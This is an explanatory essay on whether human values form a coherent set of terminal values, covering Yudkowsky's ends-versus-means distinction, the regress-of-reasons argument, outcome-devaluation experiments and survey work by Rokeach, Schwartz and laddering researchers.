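# Do human values form a coherent set of terminal values?

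## What it means to value something for its own sake

People value some things for what those things lead to and other things for their own sake. Moral philosophers have worked with this distinction between means and ends since antiquity. It now matters to engineers too, because a machine that acts on somebody's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. It is less clear how well the distinction fits actual people. Each person's ethical dispositions (what they tend to choose, approve of and condemn) may correspond to a coherent set of ends, or people may sort their values into ends and means only when asked.

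In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) uses an example to show the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else. A person who wants chocolate plans to drive to the supermarket, and so pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza by phone. The person wanted the keys only as a means of getting chocolate, so they stopped wanting the keys when the trip became pointless, but they still wanted chocolate and looked for another way to get it.

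A *terminal value* is something a person values for its own sake, not for what it leads to. Philosophers also call it an end or a final value. An *instrumental value* is something a person values because they expect it to bring about something else they value. The keys, the open car door and the drive are instrumental values. Chocolate is the nearest thing to an end in the story, although one could go on to ask whether the person wants chocolate or only the pleasure of eating it. (Whether such questions must stop somewhere is the problem of the regress of reasons, which the next section takes up.)

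A terminal value can be outweighed. Suppose a man wants, for its own sake, to save his sister from pneumonia. If he learned that her recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would withhold the medicine and grieve. It would be odd to conclude that he had only wanted her alive as a means to something else. He has more than one end, and here one outweighs another. A person can also value the same thing both for its own sake and as a means, as when someone runs for their health and also loves running.

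### Valuing a thing, and the value it has

Philosophers have often treated "instrumental" and "intrinsic" as opposites. Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that this pairing confuses two distinctions. One is whether people value a thing as an end or as a means. The other is where the thing's goodness comes from. *Intrinsic value*, in the strict sense, comes from a thing's own nature, while extrinsic value comes from some other source.

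The two distinctions are separate, because a person can value something for its own sake even if it has no intrinsic value. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives the examples of a miser who values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it does, and a child who values a tattered teddy bear in the same way, although it has no value at all. On Eric Brown's reading, given in the discussion below the blog post *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), the ancient Stoics already needed this separation because they held that health is valuable as an end but not intrinsically.

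*Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan, 1998) gives the best-known example of something people value as an end because of its relations to other things: the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen is no longer used, but someone might still reasonably value it for its own sake because of its history. A pen of identical make without that history would not be a substitute.

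In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker denies that the pen can have final value. Tucker notes that, on Kagan's own account, the pen would matter as an end because it was instrumental in bringing about a great good. But a thing has instrumental value only because something else has value. The pen's value is therefore derived, and on the usual accounts derived value is not final. Tucker would call it sentimental value instead.

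That is a serious objection to a claim about what *is* valuable, but a much weaker one to a claim about what somebody *values*. The two claims are easy to confuse, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, point out that Korsgaard herself does not clearly separate them. A collector who stores the pen in a vault, with no plan to sell it, show it or write with it, values it, rightly or wrongly, for something other than what it will lead to.

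Some heirlooms, however, are hard to classify as either ends or means. Langton imagines a man called Rudolph who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He doesn't value it for its effects, so it isn't a means, but he doesn't value it purely on its own account either. Langton therefore adds a category for things people value for the sake of something else but not as instruments. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, more simply uses "final" to mean the opposite of "instrumental", which makes the heirloom an end. The definition of a terminal value given above follows Fletcher's usage. People asked to sort what they care about into means and ends may still hesitate over the ring, and not necessarily because they are confused.

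The vocabulary varies between literatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) acknowledges that "final value" is the more suitable term for the value something has for its own sake, but keeps "intrinsic value" because it is traditional. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry for AI safety researchers, treats "terminal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms. Here "intrinsic" keeps its strict sense, so examining a hiker's mind could not settle whether wilderness has intrinsic value. What follows concerns what people value as ends, such as whether the hiker values wilderness in this way.

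### A decision system that keeps ends and means apart

English uses the same verb for "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin". Yudkowsky's remedy is to leave English behind and describe an idealised decision-maker with four parts:

- a list of possible outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
- a list of possible actions: give penicillin, or do not;
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
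- a conditional probability function, which states how likely each outcome is given each action.

A *utility function* is an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. It says how good each outcome is by the person's lights and nothing about how to get there. (Preferences have to meet certain conditions before such numbers exist, and those conditions are the axioms of utility theory.)

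The decision-maker scores each action by its expected utility, which is the utility of every outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability given the action, all added up:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,P(O \mid A)$$

In Yudkowsky's example the sister has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it.

| Action | Chance she lives | Chance she dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
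| Give penicillin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Do not give it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 |

The decision-maker picks the action with the highest score and gives the penicillin.

Penicillin does not appear in the utility function. Its advantage, 0.9 against 0.3, comes entirely from the probabilities, which represent the brother's beliefs about what causes what. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the two rows of probabilities would swap, and so would the scores. He would then fight to keep the drug away from her, even though his utility function had not changed.

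Instrumental values disappear in this bare version. Each action leads straight to an outcome, so there is no intermediate step, such as bacteria dying or a fever falling, for anyone to want. Even the black hole is part of a single outcome, "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed", which has its own number.

Bringing instrumental values back requires adding how events cause further events. Suppose state B tends to produce C, however B came about. A planner who wants C can then look for a B that leads to C, and then for an action that leads to B. We can then say that the planner wants B, but this wanting is a shortcut that saves computation, and it is only as reliable as B's tendency to produce C. For example, getting into the car is a useful step toward getting chocolate, but someone who wants chocolate wouldn't rip the car door off to get in.

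The same formalism helps answer an old argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother who cares for her son really wants only her own happiness. Someone replies that mothers have died pushing their children out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that such a mother must still have valued that choice more than the others. Yudkowsky argues that the philosopher has switched to a different claim. The first claim was about utilities, which belong to outcomes, and it meant that the mother ranks futures only by her own state of mind. The second is about expected utilities, which belong to actions, and it means only that she chose the action she rated highest, as any expected utility maximizer does, whatever its ends. The formalism therefore allows people to have ends outside their own minds, such as a son's survival.

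The formalism assumes a utility function, so it can't show that people are built this way. Yudkowsky doubts that the brain keeps the two types of value apart, since "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief. Somebody who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is also a means to people being alive and happy. Yudkowsky writes that people can't directly inspect the network that connects their values and have to reconstruct it through error-prone investigation.

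This matters for *value learning*, the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their behaviour, words or judgements. A machine that watched the brother and concluded that he values penicillin might keep recommending it after tests showed that his sister was allergic, whereas one that had worked out that he wants her alive would stop.

### Three claims and three kinds of representation

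"Do human values form a coherent set of terminal values?" sounds like one question. It contains at least three claims:

1. People have ends.
2. People, or somebody studying them, can list those ends.
3. The ends fit one ordering, so that when they conflict there is a consistent answer about which outcome the person prefers.

People can have ends without being able to list them, and without those ends being consistent. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* collects familiar remarks about not knowing one's own values, such as that of the person who thought they wanted something, tried it and found it disappointing. The essay holds that people have a best guess about their own values and update it as evidence comes in. People can also list ends they don't have. An obliging person asked for their five ultimate values will name five, whether or not they held any of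 them as ends the day before. And someone may know that they care about their parents and about their art, yet have no settled answer about what to do when the two conflict. The AI Alignment Forum entry leaves open whether humans have distinct terminal values at all, but adds that if they do, they cannot fully introspect them, and the values often contradict one another.

The word "represent" is similarly loose when someone says that a utility function or a list of ends can represent what a person values. This may mean, among other things, that the person's mind stores something that corresponds to the function or list and uses it to make decisions. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a view of this general type about preferences. They call it mentalism, and it holds that preferences are real phenomena, on a par with electrons and other things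 that scientists cannot observe directly.

Alternatively, the list may just be a useful summary of behaviour. Dietrich and List call the corresponding view behaviourism and note that it remains influential in economics. An economist could fit a utility function to a shopper's receipts and use it to predict next week's, without learning whether anything in the shopper's head resembles that function. Decision theorists also disagree about this. Wedgwood uses "utility" for a measure of an agent's preferences, and contrasts this with Lara Buchak's suggestion that a utility function might correspond to a "real mental state".

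The list may instead describe the ends a person would settle on after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. Those ends need not match anything in the person's mind today, or what they do now. A smoker who buys a packet every morning might, on reflection, put health well above cigarettes. Evidence for one kind of list therefore supports another kind only with further argument. For example, consistent choices do not show that a person has a list of ends stored in their mind, and reflection might still produce a list for someone whose choices are inconsistent.

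Three positions on the main question recur in this report. The *terminal-value view* is that people's ethical dispositions correspond, at least loosely, to a set of ends they hold before anyone asks about them. These ends may be numerous, hard to identify by introspection, partly in conflict and open to change. The *construction view* is that people pick out some of their values as terminal only when prompted, so their answers are partly a product of being asked. The *pragmatist view*, after the American philosopher John Dewey, is that ends are real but provisional, and that people revise them in light of the means needed to achieve them.

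## The argument that reasons for action end in terminal values

The oldest argument for the terminal-value view is that if a person wants one thing for the sake of a second, and the second for the sake of a third, the series has to stop at something they want for itself. Near the start of *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would never finish and desire would be "empty and vain".

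In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume makes the argument through a series of questions. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he will say sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, Hume thinks he can give no reason. The man might instead have said that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask him why he wants pleasure.

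Hume uses the passage to support a further claim, that feeling and not reason supplies people's ends. Someone can accept the regress and reject that claim. The argument about the regress alone runs like this:

1. If a person wants something only as a means, there is something further that they want it for.
2. If they want that further thing only as a means too, there is something further again, and so on.
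3. The chain cannot go on for ever.
4. The chain cannot circle back on itself.
5. So every chain stops at something the person wants, and not merely as a means.

Premise 1 defines wanting something as a means, and premise 2 applies that definition again. The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4.

### Whether a chain can go on, or go round

Premise 3 seems true of people, because a human mind is finite and can't hold an endless series of separate wants. Reasons that a man makes up when questioned later can't explain why he put his running shoes on this morning, even if he could always produce another one, the way anyone who can count can always name a larger number.

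Premise 4 is harder to defend, and neither passage argues for it. Suppose the man wants to be healthy so that he can work, to work so that he can earn money, and to earn money so that he can pay for the doctor and the gym that keep him healthy. He can then always say why he wants something without ever naming anything he wants for its own sake.

The usual reply is that value can travel round such a circle but can't start there. *Terminal vs instrumental*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who adds up all the instrumental values in a chain of events may count the same good several times. Some simple algebra makes the point sharper. Say that the man values each thing only as a means, and that each means sometimes fails, so that it is worth only a fraction of what it leads to:

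$$V_{health} = a\,V_{work}, \qquad V_{work} = b\,V_{money}, \qquad V_{money} = c\,V_{health}$$

Substituting gives $V_{health} = abc\,V_{health}$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all below 1, the only solution is zero, and the man has no reason to care about any of the three. If every link were certain, any number at all would satisfy the equations, so the circle still wouldn't explain why he cares about health as much as he does. Now suppose that he also enjoys being well, and that this enjoyment is worth $u$ to him. Then

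$$V_{health} = u + abc\,V_{health} = \frac{u}{1 - abc}$$

which is above zero, and work and money get their value from it. A larger web of wants gives more equations, but so long as the man values every item only for the sake of other items, valuing nothing at all always satisfies them.

This applies to a planner who works out what each thing is worth from what it leads to, which actual people may not do. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky suspects that people don't store the full history of their values, and a man who has forgotten why he wanted money can go on wanting it. (The later section on how ends change discusses whether money has by then become one of his ends.) So someone could have a circle of wants, even though it would do little to make sense of their actions.

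A defender of the web could also say that the man values the whole arrangement, a life in which health, work and money support one another. That seems true of many people. But if he values the whole arrangement, then that life is his end, and it is easy to miss only because it isn't the last item in a series of answers. Happiness has roughly this role for Aristotle, who calls it self-sufficient and does not count it as one good among others.

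### Running out of answers

Hume infers what the man wants from what the man can say, and this seems to me the weakest step in the argument as he presents it.

A person with no further answer may have reached an end, a means whose purpose they have forgotten, or something they do with no purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a similar conversation, in which someone explains why it is good to help others and ends up saying "It just is". The entry admits that people might stop there because they are tired of the questions, but holds that sooner or later they would have to recognise something good in its own right. Someone who stops may find it hard to tell whether they have reached an end. Yudkowsky's campaigner, who wants to ban guns to reduce crime, could easily stop one step too early, at reducing crime.

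The final reason a person gives for acting can also change with the occasion. The man in Hume's example has two different answers when asked why he wants health. Aristotle observes that the same man often identifies happiness with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor.

Aristotle's test is whether people would still choose something if nothing resulted from it, which he says is true of honour, pleasure, reason and virtue. This is a better test than whether people run out of reasons, because it doesn't depend on what reasons they can give. But it is a thought experiment, and people may be wrong about what they would choose.

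Since some behaviour has no purpose at all, showing that an action has no further purpose doesn't quite show that it expresses a terminal value. A man who jingles the keys in his pocket while he waits for a bus isn't doing it for the sake of anything further, but it would be odd to list key-jingling among his ends. Experiments on habit, described below, supply less trivial cases.

### Why most defenders think the ends are many

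If the argument is sound, every chain has an end. It doesn't follow that every chain has the *same* end. In logical notation, with $c$ for chains and $e$ for ends,

$$\forall c\,\exists e\;\text{StopsAt}(c,e) \quad\text{does not imply}\quad \exists e\,\forall c\;\text{StopsAt}(c,e)$$

Even if every chain of reasons ends in a terminal value, different chains may end in different values. Aristotle allows for this. He says that if there are several final ends, the one to look for is the most final, and he needs a separate argument to show that this is happiness. He argues that people choose honour and pleasure partly for the sake of happiness, but nobody chooses happiness for their sake. Hume lists hatred of pain as an ultimate end and also calls virtue an end.

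The argument also does not show that the ends are consistent. Someone torn between their parents and their art can have a separate chain of reasons ending in each, and the argument gives no way to tell which takes priority.

Hedonists hold that pleasure, along with the avoidance of pain, is the only end. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that a hedonist must prefer a world containing nothing but pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. Moore thought this preference absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on the question have not been hedonists.

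The entry reproduces William Frankena's 1973 list of intrinsic goods, one of the most comprehensive. Its eighteen items are life, consciousness and activity; health and strength; pleasure and satisfaction; happiness; truth; knowledge and wisdom; beauty in the things one contemplates; aesthetic experience; moral virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; justice in the sharing of goods and evils; harmony in one's own life; power and achievement; self-expression; freedom; peace and security; adventure and novelty; and reputation. The list includes almost every philosopher's answer to what is intrinsically good, but it doesn't explicitly mention wilderness or animal species.

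Frankena was listing what is good, so his list is only indirect evidence about what people value. Several items, such as security and reputation, could also be means to other items on the list. The list does suggest that people who think hard about ends have trouble reducing them to one.

Yudkowsky makes a related claim about human psychology, that what people want doesn't reduce to any simple principle. AI researchers call this the *complexity of value*. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defends a version of it with the example of shopping. A buyer may care about a product's price, safety, beauty, reliability, bulk and sustainability, and about whether the seller deserves support. Even with only 24 such criteria, the buyer would have to score the product on each and then decide, say, whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half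 times. Heylighen adds that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on.

The example shows that evaluation is complicated, which is a weaker claim than that ends are many. Hardly anyone wants a product to be small for its own sake. Many of the buyer's criteria are means, and a long list of means could serve a short list of ends. (De Font-Reaulx's model of values that people derive from other values, which a later section describes, makes use of this possibility.)

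### How drives that served reproduction became ends

The best-known explanation of why people would have many ends is the evolutionary one in Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (November 2007). Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, and people happily use contraception. If selection favours only fitness, why don't people want only fitness?

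Yudkowsky's answer depends on the order in which abilities evolved. An animal with a simple brain can't foresee that eating fat in autumn will get it through the winter and let it breed in spring, but it can find fat rewarding now. Selection therefore favoured brains that found immediate things rewarding, such as food, sex and strong alliances, because those things went along with reproduction in the long run. Much later, some of these animals became able to plan. They used this ability to pursue what they already found rewarding, since this required a much smaller change to the brain than replacing all the rewards with one explicit goal of leaving descendants.

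People therefore pursue things that once went along with reproduction, whether or not they still do. Yudkowsky's examples are chocolate, sex with birth control, and Bach on a CD. He writes that one fitness criterion became "a thousand shards of desire". Heylighen describes the same process using the psychologist Donald Campbell's term *vicarious selectors*. For example, taste stands in for natural selection when it makes an animal spit out a bitter berry that would otherwise have killed it.

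On this account, food's role in reproduction helps explain why the taste for it spread, but the person eating need not have reproduction as a goal. Someone who says they are eating "because it's delicious" isn't concealing a further wish to reproduce.

The evolutionary account is a strong argument against the idea that everyone secretly wants to reproduce. It is weaker against hedonism, because a hedonist can agree that evolution attached pleasure to many different things and still say that pleasure is the only end. To answer the hedonist, Yudkowsky needs his separate argument that people can care about things outside their own minds, as a mother does when she dies saving her son. The evolutionary account also gives no reason to expect people's ends to be consistent. If selection shaped a taste for novelty and a taste for safety at different times and for different reasons, it is unsurprising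 that they conflict.

### Taking the consequences away

Psychologists can test from behavior alone whether an animal does something as a means to an end. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter trains an animal to do something for a reward, then makes the reward unattractive and checks whether the animal still does it.

For example, a hungry rat learns that one lever brings food pellets and another brings sugar solution. The experimenter lets it eat pellets until it has had enough of them, then offers it both levers, with neither delivering anything. Withholding the food prevents the rat from learning during the test that pellets are no longer worth pressing for. It has to combine its memory of which lever brought pellets with what it has learned about no longer wanting them. The rats in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* clearly preferred the lever whose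 food they still valued.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe an experiment in which an outcome became more valuable after training. Experimenters trained thirsty animals that were not short of salt to press a lever, some for water and some for a salt solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the animals that had worked for the salt solution pressed more than the others, although the lever now delivered nothing. They had learned what the lever led to before they had any particular use for salt. This is close to Yudkowsky's decision-maker, whose beliefs about what leads to what are separate from the value of the outcomes.

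Dolan and Dayan call behaviour *goal-directed* if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal or person currently wants that outcome. A *habit* is behaviour that past rewards have reinforced and that continues regardless of the outcome's current value.

Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty (2007), in *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain*, ran a human version. Nineteen people in a brain scanner learned to choose actions that brought them tomato juice, chocolate milk or orange juice. The experimenters then fed each person one of these until they wanted no more, and scanned them again as they made the same choices without receiving any drinks. Dolan and Dayan report that people cut back selectively on the action that had led to the devalued drink. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, also differed strongly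 depending on whether people chose a devalued or a non-devalued action.

The amount of training can change the result. Dolan and Dayan describe a study by Tricomi and colleagues in which people with a little training responded to devaluation, while those with extensive training carried on as before, just as overtrained rats do. That finding needs some caution, since *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits. Human habits may be real but hard to produce in a laboratory.

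Brain damage separates the two kinds of control more clearly. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* (2017), patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, had trouble with goal-directed choice. They learned which actions brought rewards as well as other people did and gave normal ratings of how pleasant the devalued food was, but how much they liked the food didn't guide their choices in the usual way.

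These experiments are good evidence that people and rats do some things as means, but much weaker evidence about which things are ends. The juice was the goal of the action, but a person may want juice for the taste or to relieve thirst. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, the reward was virtual gold and silver coins, which participants would later exchange for money. The experimenters devalued one kind by announcing that its piggy bank was full. Coins are the "outcome" in that experiment, though they are plainly nobody's terminal value. Devaluation tests one link in a chain of reasons at a time, so somebody would have to repeat it for each link to find where the chain stops.

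The evidence on habit also limits the regress argument. When someone keeps pressing a button for a food they no longer want, there may be no good answer to what they are pressing it for. An observer who assumed that every action serves a current end would infer that this person wants the food, even though they would refuse it.

### Whether the brain has one scale of value

Choosing between tomato juice and chocolate milk is easier than choosing between money and time with a friend. Levy and Glimcher (2012) argued in *The Root of All Value* that the brain puts all such options on one scale. They reviewed brain-imaging studies and concluded that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex tracks how much a person values an option across different kinds of reward, so it can act as a common currency. If they are right, that might seem to support the idea that people's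 ends fit a single ordering.

In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value, but they deny that this shows the brain calculates a value for each option and uses it to choose. They argue that an animal can learn directly what to do in a given situation, and that much human choice may follow rules of thumb that don't require these values.

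The devaluation results don't settle this. Valentin and colleagues' finding fits the idea that the orbitofrontal cortex tracks value, but the rewards were all drinks, so it is weak evidence for a scale that also covers money and friendship. The 2017 study of patients is stronger evidence that a nearby region matters for choice, since damage there changed what people did. Still, a region could be necessary for linking actions to outcomes without holding a universal scale. Moreover, Ostlund and Balleine (2007), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Mediates Outcome Encoding in Pavlovian But Not Instrumental Conditioning*, concluded from lesions in rats that the orbitofrontal cortex helps animals learn which signals predict which rewards, but not which actions produce them.

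Hayden and Niv haven't persuaded everyone. In an encyclopedia article that cites work from 2025, the neuroscientist Rolls states without qualification that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the reward and punishment value of stimuli. But restating the claim doesn't answer their objection that a signal can track value without the choice depending on it.

The outcome matters less to the terminal-value view than it may seem. If Levy and Glimcher are right, the brain could still assign the same option different values on different days or under different descriptions, so a common scale at the moment of choice doesn't guarantee a consistent ordering over a lifetime. If Hayden and Niv are right, a person could still love their children for their own sake, even if no neuron stores how much.

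### Digging for ends

People could therefore have ends even if there is no easy way to find them. Yudkowsky, who doubts that the brain keeps ends and means apart, suggests in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people look for their ends with dilemmas of the form "Would you do X if Y?" Someone who opposes gun control because they value freedom could ask whether they would still want that freedom if it made nobody safer or happier. If so, freedom may be one of their ends, and if not, they probably value it for what it brings. But Yudkowsky warns that dilemmas can mislead and that philosophical arguments have gaps, and he calls the work "cognitive archaeology". The comparison fits only if the ends already exist, and a person who answers one of these dilemmas may be either reporting an end they already had or making up their mind for the first time.

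## What people name when researchers ask for their values

Psychologists have mostly asked people directly what matters to them, rather than giving them dilemmas. The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published the best-known early survey in 1973. In it, people rank two separate lists of values by how important each value is as a guiding principle in their own lives. One list has 18 "terminal values", desirable states of a life or of the world, such as freedom, happiness, salvation and a world at peace. The other has 18 "instrumental values", ways of behaving, such as honesty, courage and politeness.

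Rokeach called a value "instrumental" if it was a way of behaving, whether or not anyone valued it as a means. Someone who would tell the truth even if no good came of it values honesty as an end, but Rokeach's survey lists honesty as an instrumental value. Someone else may want national security only because it keeps their family safe, and they still have to rank it among the terminal values. Because Rokeach sorted the values before anyone ranked them, the rankings can't show whether people would sort them the same way, or whether they distinguish terminal from instrumental values at all.

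The ranking format also imposes an order. A finished ranking of 18 items orders all 153 pairs, with no ties or cycles, so a person with no settled view about salvation and equality still has to put one above the other. The result will always look like a consistent ordering, even if the person had none. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz raised a related problem in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), where he argued that people making ordinary choices are only loosely aware of conflicts between their values.

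Researchers have also tried to reduce the 36 values to a few underlying factors, without consistent success. Rokeach thought it unlikely that anyone could. This is weak evidence that people have many ends, because the way Rokeach chose the values made them unlikely to fall into a few groups. According to Schwartz, Rokeach collected a vast number of values from books, interviews and words for personality traits, then kept those that differed most in meaning and correlated least with one another.

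### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derived ten types of value from a theory of what human life requires: people must meet their bodily needs, coordinate with one another, and ensure that their groups survive. He arranged the types in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types on opposite sides. For example, seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping people in need. Nine of the types fall into four groups, while hedonism belongs partly to two of them, openness to change and self-enhancement.

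| Group | Types of value | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |

To test the theory, Schwartz had people rate 56 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Unlike rankings, ratings allow ties. *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) covered 20 countries, and by 1994 Schwartz had 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most samples were made up of schoolteachers or university students. For each sample, he mapped the values, placing two close together if people's ratings of them rose and fell together, then checked whether the ten types formed separate regions in the predicted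 order.

Openness to change lay opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement lay opposite self-transcendence in 94. But only ten samples perfectly matched the order of values around the circle, and the fit was somewhat better in Western countries than in the Far East and South America. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 narrower values. Their data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the distinctions between the 19 values and largely supported their order.

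Schwartz also used the 1994 data to check whether terminal and instrumental values occupy different parts of the map, as they should if people treat the two kinds differently. He had kept Rokeach's distinction in the wording, with 30 values as nouns on one list and 26 as adjectives on another. The two kinds did not separate. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), an earlier paper by Schwartz and a colleague, had reported that they did in every sample. Schwartz came to think that this kind of result was an artefact, probably caused by people using the rating scale differently on the two lists because the lists were separate. In the new survey, people chose their most and least important values on each list before rating the rest, which kept their use of the scale consistent.

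A study by Weishut, which Schwartz cites, also supports this. Weishut asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, 16 of which appeared as both nouns and adjectives, as "honesty" and "honest" would. The two forms got virtually the same ratings and appeared in the same places on the map. Schwartz dropped the distinction between terminal and instrumental values and now describes all values as goals.

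This is good evidence against Rokeach's two categories but much weaker evidence against the terminal-value view, because grammar is a poor guide to whether someone values something as an end. The map is also a poor way to detect a real difference between means and ends. Suppose many people want wealth only because it brings power. They will tend to rate both high or both low, so wealth and power will appear close together on the map, just as they would if people wanted both for their own sake.

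Schwartz's circle may partly reflect a shared understanding of the words for values. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to compare the meanings of values, for instance by sorting them into piles. Nobody had to say what mattered to them, yet the results broadly resembled the circle. Schwartz could reply that "daring" and "exciting life" are close in meaning because the same motive lies behind both. That seems reasonable, but it makes the circle less impressive as a discovery about what people want.

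### Whether the circle exists in one person

Schwartz's maps come from correlations across people. If people who love novelty tend to care less for tradition than others do, the two values will sit far apart on the map, but we learn little from this about how values fit together in any one person. But Schwartz's reasoning was about individuals, who find that pursuing one value makes it harder to pursue another. In 2017, he published a test of this reasoning with Ingwer Borg and Anat Bardi.

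They used a method called unfolding, which places people and values on the same two-dimensional map. If person $i$ sits at $x_i$ and value $j$ sits at $y_j$, the distance between them is

$$d_{ij} = \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert$$

and the model puts each person nearest to the values they rate highest. Nothing in the method requires the values to form a circle. If they do form one, then a person close to achievement must be fairly close to power and a long way from benevolence, so their ratings should fall gradually from their favourite value round to the opposite side. In five samples, from Britain, the United States and Iran, the values did form a circle, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well.

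This is probably the best survey evidence that one person's stated values are coherent. But it concerns general priorities, and two people with identical profiles might decide a hard case differently. Schwartz counts "honest" and "helpful" as parts of the same value type, benevolence, so rating benevolence highly doesn't determine whether someone should tell a friend the truth or spare their feelings.

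### Asking why until the answers stop

In a survey, the researcher supplies the values. *Laddering* is a type of interview in which people supply their own, and it comes remarkably close to Hume's conversation with the man who exercises. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Laddering* traces it to Dennis Hinkle's dissertation of 1965. The standard guide is by two marketing researchers, Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, and it works as follows:

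1. The interviewer asks how some products differ, for example by showing three brands and asking how two are alike and unlike the third. People can typically name 10 to 12 differences.
2. The interviewer picks a few of these, either by judgement or by having the person rate their importance.
3. The person says which side of each difference they prefer, such as a flavoured snack chip over a plain one.
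4. The interviewer asks "Why is that important to you?", then asks the same about the answer, and carries on until the person reaches a personal value or can go no further.
5. Researchers sort the answers into attributes of the product, consequences and values, count how often each leads to another, and chart the common links.

One woman's ladder about snack chips went like this:

flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

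An interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and the rest can't get beyond one.

People often stop well before they reach anything that Reynolds and Gutman would call a value, and the interviewer then has to prompt them to continue. This complicates the natural reading of self-esteem as the woman's end and everything before it as means. Reynolds and Gutman's examples come from interviews about wine coolers, a light alcoholic drink. One man liked a satisfying drink after work, and when the interviewer asked why that mattered, he answered: "Because it is. I just enjoy it." Hume would have stopped there, but the interviewer asked what the man would drink if he had no cooler. He said that when he drank beer he kept going until he fell asleep, which meant he couldn't talk to his wife, and the top of his ladder became "good family life".

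Another person first said they bought the small bottle out of habit, but ended up citing responsibility to their family, because a large bottle would go warm and waste money. A third saw no benefit in carbonation. The interviewer waited silently, and the person then decided that carbonation made the drink crisp and refreshing, and eventually that it was a reward for mowing the lawn, which became "accomplishment". If silence fails, interviewers can ask how the person's friends might feel, or share an embarrassing and usually made-up fact about themselves.

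Reynolds and Gutman think these techniques bring out reasons that people had but hadn't put into words. Sometimes they probably do, and the man with the beer problem is a fairly convincing example. But the transcript would look much the same if the person had bought the small bottle from habit and then come up with a respectable reason because the interviewer kept asking. I don't see how anyone could tell these apart from the interview alone.

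It also can't capture a means-end link that runs in both directions, as van Rekom and Wierenga pointed out in *Means-End Relations* (2002). Each "why" pushes people further up, so they may say that keeping their figure helps their self-esteem but have no occasion to say that self-esteem helps them keep their figure. To find out whether people see such links, van Rekom and Wierenga interviewed 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer and took the eleven goals that came up most often as ends. They then gave other students a questionnaire that covered every pair of goals in both directions. For example, students said whether feeling fine leads to personal development and, elsewhere, whether personal development leads to feeling fine.

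In a strict hierarchy, if one goal is a means to a second, the second should not also be a means to the first. But when students answered on the questionnaire that one goal served another, the odds that they also said the reverse were about 3.3 times higher on average. This estimate adjusts for how readily each student said yes and how often each goal served as a means or an end. Students varied a good deal, with 56% leaning towards two-way links and 36% towards one-way links. Employees of a Dutch software company also leaned towards two-way links when they answered similar questions about their work.

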